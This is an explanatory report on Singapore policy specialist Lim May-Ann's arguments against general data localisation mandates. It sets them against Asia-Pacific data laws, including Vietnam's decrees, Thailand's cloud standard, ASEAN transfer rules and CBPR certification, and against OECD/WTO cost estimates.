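# Lim May-Ann on cross-border data flows, data localisation and data sovereignty in Asia-Pacific

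## Who Lim May-Ann is and what the dispute is about

Lim May-Ann is a technology policy specialist in Singapore who has worked since 2011 for consultancies and industry bodies concerned with data law in Asia-Pacific. For eight years Lim led the Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA), a trade body for companies that sell cloud computing. Their customers rent storage and processing power over the internet, often from data centres in another country. The job put Lim on one side of a long dispute over whether governments should require companies to keep data inside national borders. Governments that impose this requirement usually cite privacy, security or the needs of their regulators. Lim told TechNode (2019), a news site on Chinese technology, that such requirements were not the best way to protect data or secure the cloud.

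The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a group of eleven states that negotiate common economic rules but keep their own data laws. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a looser forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, including China, Japan and the United States, that works through voluntary commitments.

### Lim's career

Lim joined TRPC, a Singapore research and advisory firm for technology policy, as research director in November 2011. AmCham Singapore's *Lim May-Ann*, a curriculum vitae, dates the promotion to managing director to 2018, but ITU's *Lim May-Ann*, a biography from late 2014, already uses that title. Lim was also ACCA's executive director from December 2013 to November 2021, and TRPC did work for the association. When the consultancy Access Partnership absorbed TRPC in June 2021, its chief executive said in the announcement that TRPC had honed its skills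 partly on that work (Access Partnership, 2021).

Lim moved across with the firm and directed its Fair Tech Institute, which worked on technology policy, until the end of 2023. Lim then spent a year as director of data governance. Since December 2024 Lim has been Access Partnership's director of multilateral relations, data policy and partnerships, and has also run the Coalition for Cybersecurity in Asia-Pacific, another industry association. Lim remains linked to ACCA as emeritus director, but Access Partnership's *Asia Cloud Computing Association* (2026) describes the association as "currently on hiatus".

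Lim has also sat on Singapore's Data Protection Appeal Panel since 2019, with a third term that runs to 2026. Under the statute, which LawPlayer's *Data Protection Appeal Panel and Data Protection Appeal Committees* reproduces, a minister appoints the members, and the chairperson may choose three or more of them to hear an appeal. The seat is a sign of Lim's standing in the field, but it does not make Lim's policy arguments the position of the panel or of Singapore.

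### The Asia Cloud Computing Association and its interest

The Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA) began in November 2010. Its primary mission was "to accelerate the growth of the cloud market in Asia", according to its 2013 paper *The Impact of Data Sovereignty on Cloud Computing in Asia*. Its members at various times included Microsoft, Cisco, AT&T, Telstra, Verizon and the storage company EMC. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei was also a member and appears in an early ACCA press release, so the membership was never purely Western. A later list in AIIA's *Asia Cloud Computing Association (Past Media Partner)* adds HP, Symantec and the data centre operator Equinix.

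The association was open about what it did for these companies. Its description in ASIFMA's *The Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA) (2020 Tech and Ops)* gives its role as making sure that the cloud community's interests "are effectively represented in the public policy debate". Out-Law News' *Concerns about data sovereignty, data flow and security are holding back cloud* more bluntly calls ACCA a group that lobbies on regulation to promote cloud adoption. Lim's own biography for the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also uses the word "lobbying" for this work. Access Partnership calls ACCA "vendor-neutral", but a body that does not favour Microsoft over Cisco can still favour cloud companies over the governments that regulate them.

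This matters because of how cloud companies make money. A provider builds large data centres and spreads their cost over customers in many countries. A law that ties data to one country can force the provider to build or rent there, whatever the size of the market. In a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) found such laws particularly burdensome for cloud providers for this reason. Many of ACCA's members would therefore gain from repealing these laws even if the public gained nothing. When ACCA estimates what these laws cost, it is worth asking who bears that cost and whether anyone without cloud services to sell has reached a similar figure.

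TechNode reported some of this context in 2019, when ACCA published procurement guidelines that argued against data localisation. Employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Equinix and Salesforce wrote the guidelines, and several of those companies did little business in China, where localisation is the law. In 2018 Microsoft had 5% of the Chinese market for software sold as an online service, and Amazon Web Services had 6% of the market for rented computing infrastructure.

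None of this shows that the guidelines were wrong. People who run data centres know a good deal about how attackers get into them. Governments have interests too. Del Giovane and colleagues point out that a state may cite cybersecurity for a localisation rule when its real aim is to protect domestic industry. Even the OECD paper's sole funder, the government of Japan, has a position, since it has promoted free data flows internationally.

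### Localisation, sovereignty and data protection

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data, or to keep a copy of it, inside the country. Some writers also include limits on sending data abroad. Del Giovane and colleagues describe examples of local storage, local copies and limits on transfers. Australia's law on electronic health records requires the system to keep personal records only in Australia, although patients and registered healthcare providers can access them from overseas. The United Kingdom lets a company hold its accounting records abroad as long as a copy stays in the country. Under measures that took effect in China in September 2022, any company handling the personal data of a million people or more had to pass a government security assessment before sending personal data abroad.

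Whether a rule like the Chinese one counts as localisation is disputed. Del Giovane and colleagues count only explicit requirements to store or process data at home, though they grant that a complete ban on transfers has the same effect. Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê, whose 2015 definition they quote, count anything that specifically encumbers the movement of data across borders, including a rule that a person must consent before their data leaves the country, and even a tax on data exports. Under the narrow definition, there were 96 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. The wide one would include much of ordinary privacy law, and a critic who uses it can count a rule as localisation even if it doesn't require anyone to move a server.

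Data sovereignty is a state's claim to legal authority over data connected with its territory or people, wherever the data is. Localisation is one way to enforce that claim, but a state can also enforce it without restricting where data is stored. Denmark has used both approaches. From 2006 its Bookkeeping Act required companies to store their accounting records in Denmark unless they met set conditions for keeping them abroad. In 2015 the Danish legislature replaced the storage requirement with a duty of access. A business may now keep its electronic records in another country if it follows Danish bookkeeping rules, can retrieve the records at any time, can open them to the authorities in Denmark, and keeps any necessary passwords in Denmark. New Zealand has a similar rule for tax records, which a business may hold overseas with the tax commissioner's authorisation.

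In the Danish case, domestic law applies even though the server is abroad, because the duty falls on a business that the Danish authorities can reach. This method would be much less useful to a government that wanted data from a foreign company with no office, staff or assets in the country.

Storing data locally does not give a state sole authority over it. The Asia Cloud Computing Association noted in 2013 that a government may claim jurisdiction over data because the company controlling it is based in its territory, because that company does business there, or because a third party within its reach has access to the data. Data on a server in Jakarta could therefore fall under Indonesian law and, through the company that runs the server, under another country's law as well. Kevin Ji, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechNode that he sees sovereignty as the Chinese state's goal,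 and that localisation helps by keeping data within Chinese jurisdiction but is not an absolute measure.

Data protection law is also distinct from data localisation. It governs how organisations collect, use and disclose information about identifiable people, and it may allow that information to go abroad on conditions. Localisation often has nothing to do with personal privacy. Only 14% of the measures that Del Giovane and colleagues collected were aimed specifically at personal data, while 13% covered business records, 13% financial data, 12% public sector data and 11% telecommunications data. A country can have a strict privacy law without requiring any localisation, or it can order banks to keep their ledgers in the country solely so that a supervisor can inspect them.

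In practice, people conflate these terms. In a report on ASEAN, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2022) gives "data sovereignty" as another name for localisation. In SMU City Perspectives' *Why can’t nations agree on data sovereignty in the digital age?*, Professor Gao of Singapore Management University says data sovereignty is much harder to define satisfactorily than sovereignty itself, and notes that many people dismiss the idea as an oxymoron.

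As ACCA's executive director, Lim addressed the same confusion in an undated webinar, *Data Sovereignty in APAC*. According to the abstract, people had applied the term to "a multitude of policy approaches", and Lim would separate its facets and examine the effect on cloud customers. Only the abstract survives in writing, and it contains no definition, so how Lim would have distinguished the facets is unknown.

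### From sovereignty to governance

ACCA changed how it framed the subject while Lim was executive director. In an undated interview that first appeared on Lifehacker Australia, Andrews reported in paraphrase that data sovereignty had once been a key area for the group, and that the discussion had since moved to the broader issue of data governance, the rules and practices that determine who may collect, use, share, move and protect data. Andrews quoted Lim directly on where this change led: "It's about cross-border data flows; how do you enable that". Lim then asked how to "lubricate" those flows.

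In an argument about sovereignty, the issue is which state has authority, and a government that feels its authority is in question can give the obvious answer of keeping the data at home. An argument about governance starts from what protection the data needs and who has to provide it, so the data could be allowed to travel if the protection goes with it. That is more promising for a trade body whose members want data to move, and it may also be more useful for a regulator. The change of vocabulary doesn't settle whether it is more useful, though, and a government worried about foreign surveillance could fairly reply that the question of which state has authority is still open.

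Lim described a practical project in which ACCA was working towards a communication protocol that would attach tags to data. Lim compared the tags to the priority marker on an email. Each field in a record would have its own tag. One might be tagged "must not leave country", while another could travel but would remain under the rules of a particular jurisdiction. A system receiving the record could then handle each field according to its tag. For example, a hospital could send test results to a specialist abroad but withhold the patient's identity number.

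The first of those tags is a concession of sorts, because ACCA's 2013 report had described an ideal country as one with no restrictions on where data can reside. The tagging scheme allows for some data staying put and is meant to stop the restriction from spreading to everything stored alongside it. Andrews doubted how far it would get. Electricity retailers, distributors and metering companies already exchange data in a shared format, but only within one industry and one country, and Andrews thought it would be a challenge to make the idea work across borders. A tag is also only an instruction, and someone still needs the legal authority to make the recipient obey it.

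Governments in the region have not shifted their focus as ACCA has. OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, a chapter of a review of digital trade in ASEAN, found that localisation measures there were becoming more numerous and more restrictive. IAPP's *Shifting Sands* (2025), the programme note for a session at a privacy professionals' conference in Singapore, described "a decisive shift toward data sovereignty" across Asia-Pacific. A programme note is weak evidence for a claim about the whole region, but the OECD's finding for Southeast Asia is consistent with it.

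### How much of the record is Lim's own view

Lim has made few direct statements on localisation, mostly short quotations in the press, such as those in TechNode and Andrews and in a 2022 interview with GovInsider. These are the best evidence of what Lim thinks, but in TechNode and Andrews Lim was speaking as the head of a trade association. The TechNode remarks were about a report that ACCA had just published, and an executive director would be unlikely to disagree with it on that occasion.

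Even an article by Lim can be written in the association's voice. The ITU biography lists a 2014 feature for the magazine *Intermedia* among Lim's publications. The feature's opening, which appears in Access Partnership's *Cloud Computing*, is in the first person plural and attributes to ACCA the finding that "unrestricted access to data" is key to fair conditions for cloud deployment.

It is hard to tell who contributed what to Lim's co-written reports. SEADS's *Cloud Computing as a Key Enabler for Tech Start-ups across Asia* lists Lim as lead author of an Asian Development Bank paper on cloud computing for start-ups. Lim also co-wrote a companion study, Access Partnership's *Cloud Computing as a Key Enabler for Digital Government across Asia*. A lead author is responsible for a paper's general argument but may not have written, or even preferred, each recommendation in it, particularly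 when a development bank is the publisher.

The Asia Cloud Computing Association's papers cover localisation most fully but are the least informative about Lim. Some were published while Lim ran the association, including *Cloud Data Regulations* (2014), a joint report with the Asia Pacific Carriers Coalition, a telecommunications group, on how to cut the cost of complying with transfer rules. Lim represented the papers' broad position to governments for years and can reasonably be held to it. The 2013 study of data sovereignty is a weaker guide to Lim's views. It lists Lim, under TRPC's name, as one of fifteen members of a working group. The association thanked the members for helping in their individual capacities and added that its views did not necessarily reflect theirs.

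## The case against general data localisation mandates

Lim made the argument most fully in 2022, speaking as ACCA's emeritus director in an interview for GovInsider's *Why data localisation may not be a panacea for data privacy woes*. Vietnam had just introduced Decree 53, which let the government require foreign internet companies to keep their Vietnamese users' data in Vietnam for at least 24 months and to open an office there.

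Lim's first point was that companies that must store data in a country may have to spend more on server rooms, data centres and local offices. Lim also noted that restrictive localisation rules may be harder to enforce. Lim said a country should instead start with a strong model for classifying data, so that it knows which data is more sensitive. It can then put "as large a padlock as you want" on the data it considers most important, without paying to store all data locally.

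Data can be protected without a rule on where it is stored. Lim credited banks from Thailand to the Philippines with leading the region in least-privilege access, which gives employees only the access their jobs require, and zero-trust systems, which keep checking who a user is after login. Both work the same way wherever the server is.

Lim argues against general mandates, which cover data whether or not it is sensitive, rather than against all localisation. GovInsider, explaining the approach, says that data directly related to national security may be best kept within the country, and nothing Lim said in the interview conflicts with that. GovInsider also says, without attributing either point to Lim, that a foreign cloud provider may protect data better than a local data centre and that localisation hampers cloud computing and AI. Lim told TechNode something close to the first point in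 2019.

### What local storage costs

Lim gave no figures. The best independent estimate is in the OECD and World Trade Organization's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), which began with an online questionnaire that 85 firms in 32 economies completed in 2022. On average, the firms expected their data management costs to rise by 16% if a country required them to keep a copy of data there, and by around 55% if it also banned them from sending the data abroad. About 30% of the firms could not estimate the cost, and 8% said that the combination would keep them out of some markets.

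These are guesses by a few companies that would have to pay. The economists combined them with trade statistics on how far data restrictions reduce exports, and put both into a model of the world economy, which gave the following results.

| If every country... | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| removed its localisation rules | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| required local storage but allowed transfers | +0.19% | +0.04% |
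| required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.95% | −0.56% |
| required local storage and banned transfers in all sectors | −8.49% | −4.63% |

Most of the damage comes from the transfer bans. Keeping a local copy raises data management costs by 16%, but these are a small part of most firms' spending, so GDP barely changes. World GDP rises slightly in the second row because countries that now have stricter rules would relax them. The executive summary gives a fall of less than 0.1% for the same scenario, which is also close to zero. A transfer ban does more harm because it makes exporting more expensive. Southeast Asia is among the regions that lose most from the bans in the third row.

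Lim's point about cost is therefore much weaker against mandates that require only a local copy of the data than against stricter ones. A government can fairly reply that such a rule will barely affect its economy, although it will certainly affect a start-up that needs servers in six countries. Poorer countries also have more at stake, since low-income economies would gain over 1% of GDP if every country removed its localisation rules.

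The model leaves out any benefits of localisation. It assumes that privacy safeguards raise sales by increasing customers' trust, but it gives localisation no such benefit, partly because OECD/WTO doubt that the location of data determines how safe it is. A government that localises data for security could object that the model excludes the benefit the policy is meant to bring. The model also predicts that world GDP would fall by nearly 1% if every country scrapped its rules on data transfers, because customers would trust companies less. That result is closer to Lim's padlock than to ACCA's 2013 ideal of no restrictions on where data can reside.

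The Singapore Fintech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) provides further evidence for Southeast Asia from a survey of 109 organisations between November 2024 and March 2025. Of these organisations, 82% were financial institutions or financial technology companies, and 65% had at least 200 employees. Among respondents, 73% expected strict rules on data transfers to raise their operating costs, and 61% expected such rules to hurt their revenue. The association also cites an increase of 16 to 55% in data management costs, but this figure comes from the OECD and WTO questionnaire, so it is not separate evidence.

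The association names no funder, but it thanks a privacy lawyer at Mastercard for guidance "instrumental in shaping the direction of this report". As a global payments company, Mastercard has an interest in moving transaction data between countries. The question about costs was also lopsided, with answers ranging from "severe increase" to "no change", so firms could not report a saving.

The question about security was more balanced, offering answers from "significantly improve" to "significantly weaken". The association reports that 58% disagreed that localisation improves data security, which probably combines firms expecting harm with firms expecting no difference. It argues that storing data separately in each country makes it harder to hunt for intruders, test defences and use global information about threats. This supports GovInsider's point about security, but the evidence is the opinion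 of regulated companies rather than a count of breaches.

### Vietnam and the problem of enforcement

Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law of 2018 contained a localisation requirement, but the authorities did not apply it until Decree 53 supplied the details in 2022, according to Han (2023), a consultant at the law firm Rouse in Vietnam. Han wrote that some points remained unclear even after the decree. This supports Lim's doubt about enforcement, though the obstacle before the decree was a lack of guidance, which a government can supply when it chooses to.

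Decree 53 has since been replaced. Its last day was 30 June 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Vietnam Cybersecurity and Data Protection*, and a new Cybersecurity Law took effect the next day. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) followed on 19 August. It keeps the 24-month minimum but treats domestic and foreign companies very differently.

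Vietnam requires domestic companies to store their users' personal information in the country, along with account data such as card details, phone numbers and recent login addresses. A foreign company has to do so only if it works in a listed field, such as social media, e-commerce or online payments, and someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law. The company must also have failed to cooperate after the authorities asked it to in writing three times within six months. The Minister of Public Security can then order it to store the data in Vietnam and open an office there, and it has 12 months to comply.

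Localisation in Vietnam is thus a penalty for foreign companies that do not cooperate. A company can avoid the server rooms and offices that worried Lim by doing what the ministry asks, but complying may have serious drawbacks of its own. GovInsider cited a Nikkei Asia opinion piece arguing that Decree 53 could give Vietnam more leverage when asking technology companies to censor content. Under the new decree, the ministry can demand the removal of propaganda against the state, normally within 24 hours.

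Domestic companies can't avoid the cost this way. Tilleke & Gibbins' *What Do Vietnam’s New Data Localization Requirements Mean for Domestic Enterprises?* (2022) called domestic companies' duties under Decree 53 "often overlooked, despite being potentially more troublesome". Under the decree, a company was domestic if it was set up under Vietnamese law and had its head office in Vietnam, so a foreign group's local subsidiary could count as domestic.

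The rules are hardest to enforce against foreign companies with no presence in Vietnam. A company that has already ignored three requests may well ignore an order to open an office. But Vietnamese internet providers must block unlawful services within 24 hours of a request, which could cut off a company's revenue from Vietnamese users. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam’s Decree 330* explains that a separate decree now sets penalties for breaches of cybersecurity and data protection rules. The storage article also doesn't forbid companies to keep another copy abroad, so the ministry doesn't have to verify that no other copy exists, which would be the hardest thing to check.

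A government can enforce a localisation rule against a company that wants to stay in its market, but some companies will leave instead. GovInsider gives the example of PayPal, which suspended its operations in Turkey in 2016 after new rules required companies to keep their information systems entirely in the country.

### Police, foreign governments and local industry

The strongest practical argument for localisation is police access to data. A detective in Hanoi investigating a fraud may need account records that a company keeps overseas. Going through the other country's authorities can be slow, and a company with no local office may ignore a direct request. If there is a copy on a local server and local staff answer to a local court, the police can ask those staff for the records or seize the copy. Sorting data by sensitivity does not provide this access, because the police often need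 ordinary data, such as the time of a login.

A dispute between Microsoft and American law enforcement shows how much access to data depends on the company that holds it rather than on the server's location. According to GovInsider, Microsoft refused to hand over data stored in a data centre in Ireland, and the legal battle ran from 2013 to 2018. It ended when new rules required companies to provide information that law enforcement properly requests, wherever they keep it. Microsoft could then no longer use the server's location as a reason to refuse, and nobody had to move the data to the United States.

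This worked because Microsoft is an American company. Vietnam similarly requires domestic and foreign companies to give the ministry user information, wherever they store it, within 24 hours of a valid request, or within three hours in an emergency. But Vietnam has much less power over a foreign company than the United States has over Microsoft, which may be why it keeps the option of requiring localisation. Lim's argument, at least as GovInsider reports it, does not solve this problem for a state in Vietnam's position, and a duty of access like Denmark's would not solve it either.

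The Microsoft case is less encouraging for a government that wants to keep data from other governments. The United States can still order an American company to hand over data from a server it runs in Jakarta. To prevent this, Indonesia would have to require both a local server and a provider that no foreign government can command. That would rule out many of the largest cloud companies and cost far more than a rule about location alone.

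Some countries that favour free trade also fear foreign governments. The United States has long promoted free data flows, but Yeong points out in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* that it now prohibits transfers of personal data to countries it regards as adversaries. These rules take account of where data is going, whereas Lim's remarks were about how sensitive it is. A government could sensibly consider both, since the same medical file may be safe in one country and at risk in another.

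Keeping data only at home can also be riskier than storing a copy abroad. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, describes how Estonia responded to cyberattacks linked to state-sponsored groups by arranging for Luxembourg to host a copy of its public-sector data. Luxembourg promised not to enter or search the data centre. Estonia has a much larger, aggressive neighbour, and a backup abroad could survive an attack that destroyed the data held in Estonia.

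The remaining argument for localisation is economic, as governments hope that local storage will bring investment in data centres and skilled jobs. *Digital Sovereignty* (Soon, Mak and Chew, 2023) found that some also want to reduce their dependence on foreign technology because they believe this dependence distributes the gains unfairly between countries. The OECD and WTO model counts firms' extra spending on domestic data services and still shows losses once countries ban transfers. However, it can't represent a young industry becoming more productive with practice, so it can't rule out a long-term gain.

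Local data centres can be foreign-owned. According to Linklaters' *Enhanced data laws in Southeast Asia*, Vietnam removed its limits on foreign ownership of data centres in July 2024, partly because of doubts that domestic data centres could meet demand and international security standards. A localisation rule may therefore bring construction and some jobs while much of the profit goes abroad.

### One bank's data under two rules

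To see what classification would change, suppose a bank in one ASEAN country wants to use a fraud detection centre in Singapore. The bank holds its customers' identity numbers, a record of every transaction, and anonymised fraud patterns. One pattern might be that thieves tend to test a stolen card with a very small payment before making a large one.

A blanket mandate with a transfer ban would keep all of this data in the country, so the fraud centre would learn nothing from the bank. If neighbouring countries had the same rule, each bank would discover a new trick only when thieves tried it on its own customers.

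Under classification, the identity numbers would go into the strictest class and stay in the country. The bank would keep a full copy of the transactions for its supervisor and send a second copy to Singapore, with a random code in place of each identity number. The fraud patterns could go anywhere. The identity numbers would be restricted as tightly as under the blanket mandate, but the fraud centre could do its work.

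The tagging project that Lim described to Andrews would attach these decisions to the data. The identity number field would carry the tag "must not leave country", and the bank's software would remove that field from anything sent abroad. The transaction fields would carry a tag to show that the home country's rules still apply. The fraud patterns would need no restriction.

The first tag is easier, because the bank can obey it before any data leaves. The tag on the transactions has to work in Singapore, so the fraud centre's software must be able to read it, and it must mean the same thing in both countries. The bank can also require the centre by contract to respect the tag, but a contract between two companies doesn't bind a government, so the centre could not cite it to refuse a lawful demand from the Singapore police. Yeong makes the related point that companies cannot contract out of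 localisation, because it belongs to public law.

Tags are also awkward to apply to derived data. The fraud patterns are derived from the transactions, so someone has to decide whether the restriction on the transactions also applies to the patterns. Usually it need not. But if a pattern describes three customers in a small town, a neighbour could probably identify them, so the bank should not treat the pattern as anonymous.

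Sorting data costs money too. Of the firms that answered the OECD/WTO questionnaire, 70% said it would be costly to separate their data by type or geographical origin. A small firm might find it cheaper to treat all its data as sensitive and store it all domestically. For that firm, classification would have much the same effect as the mandate Lim wanted to avoid.

Data classification also has supporters who do not sell cloud services. In work funded by a research centre at the National University of Singapore, Soon and colleagues recommended that Singapore adopt a classification framework for data that crosses borders.

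### Thailand's "high impact" data

Thailand has put a rule of this kind into law. Its National Cyber Security Committee adopted a cloud security standard in September 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NCSC Standards for the Maintenance of Cybersecurity in Cloud Computing Systems* records it as a localisation requirement for "high" impact information systems. According to Linklaters, the main data centre for high impact data must be in Thailand, while the backup may be in Thailand, elsewhere in Southeast Asia or in Hong Kong. The standard took effect on 10 September 2026, as NT (2026), the state telecoms company that provides the Thai government's central cloud, confirmed that month.

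On paper, this is close to what Lim recommended. The strictest rule covers only the top class of data, and even that data can have a backup abroad. It also doesn't cover every business. Mondaq's *Thailand Issues Draft Cybersecurity Standards for Cloud Services* describes a May 2024 draft that applied to government agencies, regulators, critical infrastructure operators and cloud providers.

But Linklaters calls the term "high impact data" vaguely defined, and a vague top class tends to grow. A hospital's patient records presumably belong in it, but its appointment list is harder to place. An official who puts the list in a lower class may be blamed if it leaks, while putting it in the top class only makes the hospital pay a little more for storage. If enough officials choose the top class for this reason, most data ends up there and the country has a general mandate again.

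The Thai authorities may have an economic reason to define the top class of data broadly. Linklaters suggests that the rule may be meant to attract investment as well as to protect data, and a broader class means more business for Thai data centres. The firm saw a similar problem in a draft of Vietnam's Data Law, which required official approval before "core" or "important" data could leave the country. The draft defined both terms so loosely that companies could not foresee when they would need approval.

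Thailand may have a partial remedy. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Lays Out New Cybersecurity Standards* (2024) describes a separate notification, due to take effect in January 2025, that sets standards for assigning data and information systems to security categories. If agencies use those categories to decide what counts as high impact, the cloud rule could stay narrow, but the rule has been in force for less than three months, so it is too soon to tell. Thailand could also publish a list of what belongs in the top class and require agencies to give written reasons for adding anything else.

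## Comparing national data laws and connecting them

Thailand's cloud standard applies only in Thailand, so a company with staff in Bangkok, Jakarta and Hanoi has to follow three sets of rules. During Lim's years with ACCA, it published several comparisons of such rules from the point of view of buyers and sellers of cloud services.

### What ACCA compared

In its 2013 study of data sovereignty, the Asia Cloud Computing Association scored 14 countries against an imaginary ideal one. The ease of moving data across the border counted for 40% of the score, consistency with international norms for 20%, stable and fair regulation for 20%, and access to cloud services for 10%. Liability rules and the safety of data from official demands together made up the last 10%. Japan came first with 80%, just ahead of New Zealand and Singapore. Malaysia scored 67%, Indonesia and Thailand 62%, the Philippines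 59% and Vietnam 56%. China came last with 48%.

The order at the top depends on the weights given to the five criteria. If they all counted equally, Singapore would come first and Japan third, but China, Vietnam and the Philippines would still be at the bottom.

Malaysia's privacy law came into force in November 2013, too late for the main scores, so ACCA modelled its effect separately. In that model, Malaysia's marks rose slightly on three criteria, but its mark for cross-border movement fell from 73% to 69% because the law limited where data could go. Under the study's weights, Malaysia's overall score would fall by almost a point.

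ACCA listed a clear privacy law among the features of the leading countries, but it objected to Malaysia's limit on which countries data could be sent to and was unsure how Malaysia would enforce it. The doubt was reasonable, because Malaysia never approved any country under this system and replaced it in 2024, according to Paulger (2026) in *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region*, a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum.

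Lim belonged to the working group for the 2013 study and was running ACCA when it published its 2018 review of cross-border data flows in India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam. Lim was therefore answerable for the review but did not necessarily write it. The review looked for rules in each country that helped or blocked data transfers, and for industries that stood to gain from such transfers.

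The same goes for the editions of ACCA's Cloud Readiness Index published in those years. The index ranks Asia-Pacific economies on privacy and regulation, but also on physical infrastructure such as internet connections and power supply. A country can therefore rise in the ranking by laying internet cables, so the index is a poor guide to data transfer rules.

### The rules in 2026

The OECD's *Digital Trade Review of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* sorts ten ASEAN members by how they control cross-border data transfers. Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand let companies send personal data abroad under safeguards that the law sets out in advance. In Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei, the authorities tend to decide case by case. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had little or no regulation of transfers as of December 2025. The review does not cover Timor-Leste, ASEAN's newest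 member.

The table combines the OECD's findings with Paulger's, which run to July 2026.

| Country | How a company can send personal data abroad | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Contract, binding rules within a corporate group, or certification | Sets the standard of protection and recognises certain certificates |
| Malaysia | Its own assessment of the destination, or a contract, group rules or certification | Issues guidelines |
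| Philippines | Contract that protects the data at least as well as Philippine law | Sets the standard of protection |
| Thailand | Contract, certification or group rules | Certifies group rules; can approve countries but has approved none |
| Indonesia | Equivalent protection at the destination, or else binding safeguards, or else consent | Has not issued the detailed rules or set up the regulator |
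| Vietnam | Written assessment of the transfer's impact | Receives the assessment and can stop the transfer |

Indonesia's law, enforceable since October 2024, is not especially strict as written, but a company can sign a careful contract and still not know whether it counts as "adequate and binding" protection. The government consulted on detailed rules in 2023 and could remove much of this uncertainty by issuing them.

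Vietnam is less restrictive for ordinary personal data than its place in the OECD's grouping suggests. A company can start a transfer without waiting for permission, and then has 60 days to file its assessment. Since January 2026, transfers needed for payments, hotel bookings or managing employment agreements have been exempt from this filing. But the assessments go to the Ministry of Public Security, which can suspend a transfer on national security grounds, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 5% of its annual revenue.

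Vietnam is stricter with data that it considers important to the state. A company must give five days' notice before sending "important" data abroad and needs approval to send "core" data. An official list now names the types of data in each class, which partly answers the complaint that the draft law was too vague. Paulger warns that the list is long and that the government can change it more easily than a law.

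Some of China's free trade zones, by contrast, publish lists of restricted data, and eligible companies in those zones can send anything else abroad without the usual transfer procedures.

India also combines open rules with strict ones. From May 2027, its privacy law will allow transfers to any country that the government has not restricted. But payment companies must already store their transaction data only in India, and the government can order the largest handlers of personal data to keep certain kinds of that data in the country.

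Localisation has grown alongside these transfer laws. The OECD counted two localisation measures in ASEAN in 2012 and 12 in 2023. Ten of the 12 were in the strictest category, which requires local storage and processing and either bans transfers or allows them only with case-by-case permission. Five of those ten were Indonesian. Singapore had one measure, a mild rule on company records.

A single label for a country can mislead. Thailand is among the more open countries for personal data, yet the OECD put Thailand's draft cloud standard in the strictest category of localisation. A Thai hospital could have a valid contract for sending patient records abroad and still have to keep its main data centre in Thailand.

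### Identical laws, recognition and interoperability

Passing the same law is evidently not enough to connect two countries' systems if only one has the regulations and experience to apply it. Brunei's law is close to Singapore's, and its provision on transfers is nearly identical, but Brunei has not yet issued the regulations that would tell companies which safeguards satisfy it. The OECD puts Brunei in the restrictive group, partly because the government can grant exemptions at its discretion.

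Under recognition, a government decides that another country's law, even if it differs from its own, protects data well enough for companies to send data there. The European Union does this through adequacy decisions. Asia-Pacific governments have been slow to use this power. Thailand and Australia can approve other countries, but neither had done so by July 2026. Malaysia now leaves the judgement to companies, which must assess either the destination's law or the protection the data will receive there, and renew the assessment every three years.

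Interoperability requires less of governments. They keep their different laws, and a company uses a tool, usually a contract or a certificate, that meets the requirements of both. China and Hong Kong have a standard contract for personal data moving between Hong Kong and nine cities in Guangdong province. It reduces paperwork, but the recipient may not pass the data to anyone outside the area, even a company in its own group.

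The ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses, a looser tool of this kind, are standard terms that ASEAN officials endorsed in 2021 and that companies can choose to put in their contracts. The terms bind companies that sign them, but whether signing is enough to permit a transfer depends on national law. Thailand and Malaysia name the clauses as an acceptable safeguard. In Vietnam, a company that signs them must still file its assessment unless an exemption applies.

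Data free flow with trust (DFFT), which Japan put forward and the G20 endorsed in 2019, is an overarching principle for all these tools. It holds that data should cross borders freely where it stays protected. It doesn't define how much protection is enough or give anyone a right to send data, so a bank, for example, cannot cite it to a regulator as the legal basis for a transfer. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Harmonising approaches for data free flow with trust* (2024), a speaker said a Japanese participant had described DFFT as a "high level concept" that was useful for driving international discussion.

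The principle is still useful for judging laws. The OECD considers the rules in Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand consistent with it. The OECD also cites an estimate, from the OECD and WTO model discussed earlier, that world GDP would rise by 1.8% if every country adopted open rules with safeguards. This estimate rests on the same assumption about trust.

Lim does not appear to have taken a public position on DFFT or on Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), the certification scheme that began in APEC. IAPP's *May Ann Lim, CIPP/A*, a professional biography, lists APEC and ASEAN among the organisations Lim has worked with, but that isn't an endorsement of CBPR. The 2013 study gave credit to countries that had joined regional frameworks that simplified compliance. This is ACCA's view, though it fits Lim's later interest in easing data flows.

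### How CBPR certification works

CBPR certifies companies rather than countries, although a company can be certified only if its government takes part.

1. A government joins the scheme. It needs a regulator that can enforce privacy rules against companies, and an approved body, known as an accountability agent, to do the certifying.
2. A company applies to the agent and explains how it collects, uses, secures and shares personal data, and how people can see and correct their own records.
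3. The agent checks this against the scheme's requirements and tells the company what to fix.
4. If the company passes, the agent certifies it and the scheme adds it to a public directory. The company has to renew the certificate every year.
5. If the company later breaks its commitments, people can complain to the agent, which can withdraw the certificate. The regulator can also act under domestic law.

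A separate certificate, Privacy Recognition for Processors, covers companies that only handle data on another company's instructions.

Domestic law still determines whether a certificate is a valid ground for sending data abroad. A certificate doesn't override a localisation rule or stop the police from demanding data. If a national law gives people stronger rights than the scheme does, the company must respect those too.

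According to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, Singapore law treats an overseas company that holds the certificate as bound to protect the data to a comparable standard, but the sender should check that the company is certified. Hogan Lovells' *The Global Cross Border Privacy Rules* therefore slightly overstates the effect of Singapore's recognition when it describes it as "eliminating additional compliance requirements".

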